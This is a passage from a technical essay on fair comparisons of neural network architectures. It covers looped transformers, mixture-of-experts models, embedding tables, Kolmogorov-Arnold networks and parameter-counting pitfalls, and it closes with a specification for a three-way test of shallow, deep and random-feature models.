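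| Layers stored | Accuracy, run once | Accuracy, looped to 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | Not applicable |

The three-layer looped model scored 57 points higher than the ordinary 12-layer model, with the same computation and a quarter of the parameters in its layers. Neither depth nor parameter count can explain the difference, because the two models are equally deep when each pass through a layer is counted, and the looped model is smaller.

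The Ouro study suggests that looping suits the task because the task applies the same rules repeatedly. A looped model can store the rules of arithmetic once and use them in every loop, whereas an ordinary model has to learn them separately in each layer that needs them, which takes more examples. The study also found that looped models needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts together, such as who taught the instructor of a given person's teacher.

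*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can simulate an ordinary one that has few distinct layers while being only slightly larger. This applies to problems that a network can solve by repeating a few operations, but it gives no reason to expect an advantage from looping when every layer has to do something different.

The effect also appears in models without attention. In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) tested Mamba models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing all positions. On the same arithmetic task, four Mamba layers looped six times scored 99.4%, while 24 separate layers scored 37.5%. On ordinary text, however, deeper models without looping had lower perplexity at equal compute, as with transformers.

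The high scores of large looped models are weak evidence about architecture. The Ouro model with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops scored 90.9% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, while Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters, scored 62.3%. On MMLU, a broad test that relies more on knowledge, Ouro scored 74.6% and Qwen 76.6%. But Ouro performs roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, and it was trained on different data from Qwen. Running Ouro for eight loops, instead of the four it was trained with, lowered its MMLU score to 72.2%.

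### When training text is scarce

Extra parameters can make a model worse if there is too little text to train them. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained each model on ten passes through the same 100 million words. They measured accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in each of many pairs. The table gives averages over three runs.

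| Layers stored | Layers executed | Parameters | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 97 million | 75.21% |
| 12, looped four times | 48 | 97 million | 76.16% |
| 24 | 24 | 180 million | 73.84% |
| 48 | 48 | 350 million | 70.80% |

The looped model scored 5.4 points higher than the 48-layer model, using the same computation per prediction and just over a quarter as many parameters. Hotta and colleagues registered this comparison in advance and tuned the learning rate separately for the deeper models, so a lucky choice of test or a poor learning rate is unlikely to explain the gap.

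Most of the looped model's advantage comes from having fewer parameters rather than from looping. The 12-layer model without loops scored only 0.95 points lower, which is not a statistically significant difference. The larger models fitted the training text better (average training loss was 1.26 nats for 48 layers and 1.88 for 12) but did worse on grammar, which looks like overfitting. Stronger regularisation or fewer passes through the text might have helped the 48-layer model, so the result applies to this training recipe, not to deep models in general.

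### Parameters that most tokens do not use

If storing facts takes parameters but little computation, mixture-of-experts models should be good at it. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with the biography test. A model with 32 experts per layer used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token, yet it stored about 1.5 bits per parameter across all its parameters, just 1.3 times less than an ordinary model. That is about 17 bits for each parameter used on a given token.

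Li found a similar pattern in released models. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameter count explained 67% of the variation in factual recall, while the number of parameters used per token explained 41%. However, models with more parameters are often trained on more text as well, which may account for part of the relationship.

Allen-Zhu and Li note that mixture-of-experts models often perform worse than ordinary models with the same total parameter count. Mixture-of-experts models can store nearly as many facts, so the gap probably has another cause. They do far less computation per token, which is a plausible explanation.

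Looping can add some of that computation back, but it is difficult to combine with experts. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier projects usually stopped at two loops because more brought no benefit. The paper identifies two causes. The numbers passed from loop to loop grow until training becomes unstable, and the router tends to choose the same experts every time, so later loops repeat earlier work. The paper's design scales down each layer's contribution, feeds the input back in at each loop and gives every loop its own router.

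At nearly equal compute, a model with 700 million parameters did best with five loops. Its perplexity was 16.54, compared with 18.36 for the model without loops, a reduction in loss of 0.10 nats. Average accuracy on other tests rose only from 38.8% to 39.5%.

This seems to contradict the finding that looping raises the loss at equal compute. One explanation is that loops are more useful when each can use different experts, and therefore different parameters. But the design also changes how layers combine their outputs, and with five loops it updates the weights twice per batch of text. The result from He and colleagues shows that this combination of changes works, but not how much of the gain comes from looping.

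### Experts or embeddings

Embedding tables, like experts, can hold parameters that most tokens do not use. A model reads only one row of its embedding table for each token, so lengthening the table adds almost no computation. In *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added large tables for sequences of two or more recent tokens. There are far too many such sequences to give each its own row, so a fixed formula assigns them to rows, and some sequences share a row.

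Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Meituan, trained models on 300 billion tokens and compared extra embeddings with extra experts at the same total parameter count. With 280 million parameters in use per token, the better choice depended on how many experts the model already had. In a model with few experts, adding more experts lowered the loss further than adding embeddings did. Embeddings became the better addition once the total parameter count was about 12 times the number in use. They fell behind again when the total reached a little over 20 times the number in use and embeddings made up about half of it. The researchers therefore recommend using no more than half of a model's parameters for embeddings.

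This crossover point depends on the model's width and depth. When the model was widened to 1.3 billion parameters in use, with the number of layers fixed, embeddings kept their advantage even when total parameters were 50 times the number in use. Their advantage shrank in deeper models. The embedding tables also needed suitable scaling. In an early version, the first attention layer's output was about ten times as large as the embedding signal and masked it. Correcting this lowered the loss by 0.02 nats without changing the model's size.

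Liu and colleagues used these findings to build LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters in total, more than 30 billion of them in embeddings. It uses 2.9 to 4.5 billion parameters per token, depending on the text. In their tests, it outperformed a model of the same total size that had experts in place of the extra embeddings.

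## How the choice of what to match changes the answer

The same training runs can make either of two models look better, depending on which parameters one counts. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 2,048. In one experiment, they froze the input embedding table at its random starting values and trained everything else.

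The input and output embedding tables each have a row for every one of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary, so their parameter counts grow in proportion to the model's width, while those of the layers grow with the square of the width. In a narrow model, the two tables therefore hold most of the parameters. The parameter counts below, in millions, follow from the architecture.

| Width | Input table | 12 layers | Output table | Total | Trainable with input table frozen |
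|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 15.2 | 8.8 |
| 512 | 25.8 | 37.7 | 25.8 | 89.3 | 63.5 |
| 2,048 | 103 | 604 | 103 | 810 | 707 |

Kalra and Barkeshli compared the lowest loss that frozen and fully trained models reached at each width. Under the standard parametrisation, the usual rules for setting starting weights and learning rates, the frozen models did slightly worse when narrow and about equally well when wide. Matching the models by total parameters gives the same result. Counting only trainable parameters reduces the narrowest frozen model's count by 42% and the widest's by 13%. The losses stay the same, but the narrow frozen models now have a lower loss than fully trained models with the same number of trainable parameters.

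Kalra and Barkeshli consider the comparison by total parameters unfair because embeddings make up most of the small models' parameters. But a frozen embedding table still takes up memory, and looking up a row takes almost no computation whether or not the table was trained. Models of equal width therefore need about the same computation per prediction, so freezing brings no advantage when models are compared by computation.

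The reversal also depends on the learning rate. The standard rules in this study lower the embedding table's learning rate as the model gets wider, while the maximal update parametrisation (µP) keeps it constant. Under µP, the frozen models did worse by either count. They may therefore have seemed efficient under the standard rules partly because the embedding table was poorly trained in the models they were compared with. The study used a single random seed for each configuration.

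### Other effects of counting

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) describes a similar problem with depth. The study enlarged networks for playing video games by making them either wider or deeper. At a given training budget, the best model seemed to have far fewer parameters when the networks were made deeper than when they were made wider. This was an artefact of leaving one layer out of the count. That layer would have contributed 16% to 90% of the parameters but at most 2% of the computation. The two results were much closer when the study measured size by operations per prediction.

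The way parameters are counted also affected a disagreement about the best size for a language model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best parameter count grows as the 0.73 power of training compute, while the later Chinchilla study found a power of 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, the best model would be 29 times as large by the first estimate and 10 times as large by the second. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide to comparing architectures in particle physics, attributes the difference to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count, unsuitable learning-rate schedules for small models and uneven tuning.

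Networks matched on computation can still differ in running time. In the guide's measurements, deeper networks take more processor time for the same number of operations. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) argues that no single measure of efficiency is enough, since speed also depends on the hardware and the program.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

Each connection in an ordinary network multiplies its input by a weight, while each connection in a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) applies its own learned curve, usually a spline made of polynomial pieces. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs with ordinary fully connected networks at equal parameter counts and at equal computation.

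For a spline of degree K with G intervals, a KAN connection has G + K + 3 parameters and needs about

9K(G + 1.5K) + 2G − 2.5K + 3

operations. With K = 3 and G = 5, that is 11 parameters and 262 operations, compared with one parameter and two operations in an ordinary network. At equal parameter counts, the KAN therefore does about 12 times as much arithmetic. The ratio can be larger in practice. *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) gives 52.9 million operations for a KAN and 1.63 million for an ordinary network, each with about 914,000 parameters.

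The extra arithmetic matters most in fitting mathematical formulas, the task where KANs looked best. At equal parameter counts, the KAN had the lower test error on seven of eight formulas. At equal computation, it did better on two, worse on one and about equally well on the rest. In judging whether sentences are grammatical, the KAN seemed better at equal parameter counts and the ordinary network seemed better at equal computation. The ordinary network was better on eight image data sets in both comparisons.

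Yu and colleagues then gave the ordinary network a spline as its activation function. It matched or beat the KAN on all eight formulas, so most of the KAN's advantage came from the activation function rather than from placing a separate curve on every connection. They recorded the best test error reached during training, which makes both networks look better than they would on new data. Their settings also allow 48 versions of the KAN per formula and 24 of the ordinary network. Both choices make the exact margins doubtful, but trying more versions should have helped the KAN.

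The result applies to standard KANs, not to every possible design. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces the single-input curves with learned functions of several inputs, stored as spline lookup tables. When tested on imitating another network, this design needed up to six times fewer operations than an ordinary network of the same accuracy.

Data augmentation can distort a comparison as much as the activation function can. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues' fully connected network gained more from deformed copies of the training images than Urban and colleagues' fully connected student networks of a fixed size gained from extra hidden layers. If only one of two networks trains on altered images, the difference in their performance may have little to do with their structure.

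### Settings tuned for another shape

A learning rate that suits a shallow transformer can be wrong for a deep one. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tuned settings on two-layer models and reused them in much deeper ones. They compared two sets of rules for adjusting the settings, µP, which accounts for width, and CompleteP, which also accounts for depth. CompleteP scales down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers. The table gives the validation loss for two shapes with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embedding tables.

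| Rules | 32 layers, width 1,984 | 179 layers, width 832 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| µP | 2.302 | 2.386 | 0.084 |
| CompleteP | 2.286 | 2.330 | 0.044 |

Nearly half of the apparent penalty for depth came from the settings. The 32-layer model remained better, and the best ratio of width to depth was the same under µP and CompleteP. But shape mattered less under CompleteP. At this size, models with up to about 97 layers came within 1% of the best loss, compared with about 44 under µP. Separate tuning at each depth might have helped the µP models too.

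Dey and colleagues argue that *Gemstones* favored shallow models because its learning-rate rule put deep ones at a disadvantage. *Gemstones* warns that such recommendations depend heavily on the experimental design and on which models go into the fit. The same learning-rate problem could explain part of the large depth penalty that Fahim and Karim reported.

Width can cause the same problem. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained small convolutional networks under the standard rules, the best learning rate rose with width. Training the first layer faster removed most of this increase.

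Rules for transferring settings still need checking. In the particle-physics guide, which used a refined version of CompleteP, the best learning rate stayed the same across widths but fell roughly with the square root of depth. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports a small loss in performance when the learning rate comes from a model with only 58 million parameters.

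### Training for the same number of steps

Comparing networks after the same number of training steps favours the one that learns faster at the start. In Neyshabur's experiments, a deep convolutional network's lead over a shallow one shrank with longer training, so stopping early would have overstated the benefit of depth.

Researchers cannot always use intermediate results from one long run in place of separate shorter runs. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so a model halfway through a long run usually has a higher loss than one whose schedule ended at that point. *How to scale your HEP ML models* therefore recommends a separate run, with its own learning rate and batch size, for each training length.

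Repeating a comparison with half the training helps show whether undertraining affects the result. The study of lookup-table KANs plots results for ordinary networks trained until they had almost stopped improving, and for the same networks after half as many steps. If the two curves nearly coincide, insufficient training probably doesn't explain why the ordinary network needs more computation.

### One run and one test

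Networks with the same architecture and settings can differ in accuracy because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Alves and Vicente (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, trained ten copies each of four small transformers that differed only in their feed-forward layers. On 59,875 pairs of sentences from the BLiMP grammar test, average accuracy ranged from 62.4% to 63.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. One Kolmogorov-Arnold (KAN) variant led the ordinary network by 0.7 points, but the ordinary network had the highest score on a supplementary set of BLiMP questions.

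The ranking also depended on the measure. The KAN variants had lower validation loss than the ordinary network, but validation loss did not predict how the networks ranked on the grammar test.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With ten runs of each network, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/10) = 0.13 points, so a true gap of 0.25 points would be barely detectable. With one run of each, the standard error is 0.42 points, and an observed gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

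### The scale of random weights

Training can correct unsuitable starting weights in an ordinary network, but a random-feature model keeps them, so their scale is one of its most important settings. For random waves that approximate a Gaussian kernel, the scale determines how similar the model treats two inputs as being. If the inputs are one unit apart and the kernel's width s is 1, their similarity is 0.61. With s = 10, it is 0.995, so the model barely distinguishes them. With s = 0.1, it is practically zero, so a training example provides almost no information about its neighbours. All three models have the same number of trainable parameters and the same total number of parameters.

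Alves and Vicente describe the same difficulty in KANs built from fixed Gaussian curves. If the curves are too wide, the first layer's features become nearly indistinguishable, and if they are too narrow, the fitted function becomes too rough. The scale can even reverse a comparison, as it did in He and colleagues' bounds when trained and fixed units were compared per trainable parameter.

### Comparing at a single size

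Which of two architectures is more accurate can also depend on their size. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best ordinary network was slightly but consistently more accurate than the best KAN. It also had many more parameters, so the study repeated the comparison with smaller ordinary networks and qualified its conclusion for small models. The best of these smaller networks still had 11 hidden layers, which suggests that reducing width hurt accuracy less than reducing depth.

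The best shape may also change with size. For the particle-physics transformers, the best ratio of width to depth grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. If that relationship held exactly, the best models would get wider as they grew but keep the same number of layers. A ratio chosen at one size would then suit larger models less and less.

A small data set can hide the effect of network size. The guide also reports an experiment in which networks with one hidden layer learned to classify particle jets from compressed descriptions. With fewer than about 100,000 jets, a network of eight units did at least as well as any larger network given the same training computation. Comparing sizes became informative only with more data.

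### The Fashion-MNIST comparison in detail

The study by Jalili Torkamani and colleagues has several of these faults and is small enough to examine in full. The table gives the test accuracy for all eight runs.

| Learning rate | Penalty on large weights | One hidden layer, 95,410 parameters | Three hidden layers, 561,470 parameters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 88.22% | 87.56% | −0.66 |
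| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 88.06% | 87.63% | −0.43 |
| 0.0005 | None | 87.68% | 88.77% | +1.09 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 88.52% | 87.90% | −0.62 |

The larger network won in only one run, which also had the lowest validation loss of all eight. The best version of the smaller network was 0.25 points less accurate than that run but had the same test loss, 0.3300 nats. The ranking therefore depends on the measure as well as the settings.

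Neither network was tuned thoroughly. The larger one did best at the lower of only two learning rates tried, so an even lower rate might have helped it. Its best run also used about 3.6 times as much training computation as the smaller network's best run, even though it stopped after 13 passes through the data instead of 21.

The gap of 25 images is statistically significant at the 5% level only if one network was right and the other wrong on fewer than about 163 images. The standard error of the gap is about √m images, where m is the number of images on which only one network was right. Each network misclassified more than 1,100 images, so m was probably higher than 163, but the study did not report the individual predictions needed to check. The test also would not account for variation between training runs.

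With this data set and these settings, making the network deeper and nearly six times as large brought no consistent improvement. The results cannot show that either depth or parameter count is useless, because a benefit from one could have offset harm from the other.

Two more networks would help separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count. One would have a single hidden layer of 706 units and 561,280 parameters, almost as many as the larger network. The other would have three hidden layers of 96 units and 94,954 parameters, almost as many as the smaller network. With all four networks, researchers could compare depths at each parameter count and parameter counts at each depth, preferably over several runs.

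### One model against two baselines

If an architecture has few parameters but uses each of them several times, no single baseline can match it on both parameter count and computation. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* therefore compares its looped models, which have 12 layers and can run each layer up to three times, with two baselines. One also has 12 layers, with slightly wider feed-forward networks to equalise the parameter count. The other has 36 separate layers to equalise the computation per prediction.

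| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Loss on mathematics (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| Looped, 12 layers | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| Equal parameters, 12 layers | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| Equal computation, 36 layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |

The looped model did better than a baseline with the same parameter count on both mathematics and commonsense questions. Compared with a baseline that used the same amount of computation, it was still better at mathematics but worse on commonsense questions. The pattern was the same when the researchers added trainable memory to the looped model and enlarged both baselines to match.

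The design has gaps, however. All the models used the same peak learning rate, which may not have suited the 36-layer baseline. The versions that could loop five or seven times had no baseline with equal computation. The mathematics score measures how well a model predicts the text of solutions, not how often its own answers are right.

### Specification of a fair three-way test

A fair test of shallow, deep and random-feature models can follow the procedure in *How to scale your HEP ML models*. The procedure limits one resource and compares the best results each architecture can achieve within that limit. It then repeats the comparison for other resources, because the ranking may change.

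For images with 784 inputs and ten classes, the following designs come as close as possible to each budget without exceeding it. They extend the earlier 100,000-parameter example to a range of sizes.

| Budget | Shallow: units | Deep: units in each of three layers | Random features, trainable count matched | Random features, total count matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 31 | 29 | 2,499 | 31 |
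| 100,000 | 125 | 100 | 9,999 | 125 |
| 400,000 | 503 | 290 | 39,999 | 503 |
| 1,600,000 | 2,012 | 717 | 159,999 | 2,012 |

The test should include a second task with few inputs, where adding layers at a fixed parameter count reduces width much more than it does with many inputs. With 20 inputs and one output, a network of at most 10,000 parameters can have 454 units in one hidden layer or 64 in each of three. The second task could use a simulated target built in stages, for which theory predicts a benefit from depth.

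The other requirements are:

- Every model gets the same number of tuning trials at every size. For trained networks, the trials cover the learning rate, batch size, starting weights and weight penalty. For random-feature models, they cover the scale of the random weights and the ridge penalty.
- All models use the same data augmentation and choose from the same activation functions.
- Training continues until validation loss stops improving, and a repeat with twice as many steps confirms that the ranking does not change.
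- The number of training examples varies, so that no conclusion rests on a random-feature model near its interpolation threshold.
- Researchers choose settings on validation data, then train at least ten new copies of each model with different random seeds and use the test set once.
- Separate plots show test error against trainable parameters, total parameters, training computation and running time.

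Adding a deep network with random inner weights as a fourth model would show whether depth helps when only the output layer is trained.

The plots would then let readers directly compare the effects of structure and parameter count. If a deep network with 100,000 parameters has the same test error as a shallow one with 400,000, adding depth reduces error on that task as much as quadrupling the shallow network's parameters. If the two curves differ at a given size by less than the variation between runs, the test shows no effect of depth at that size.
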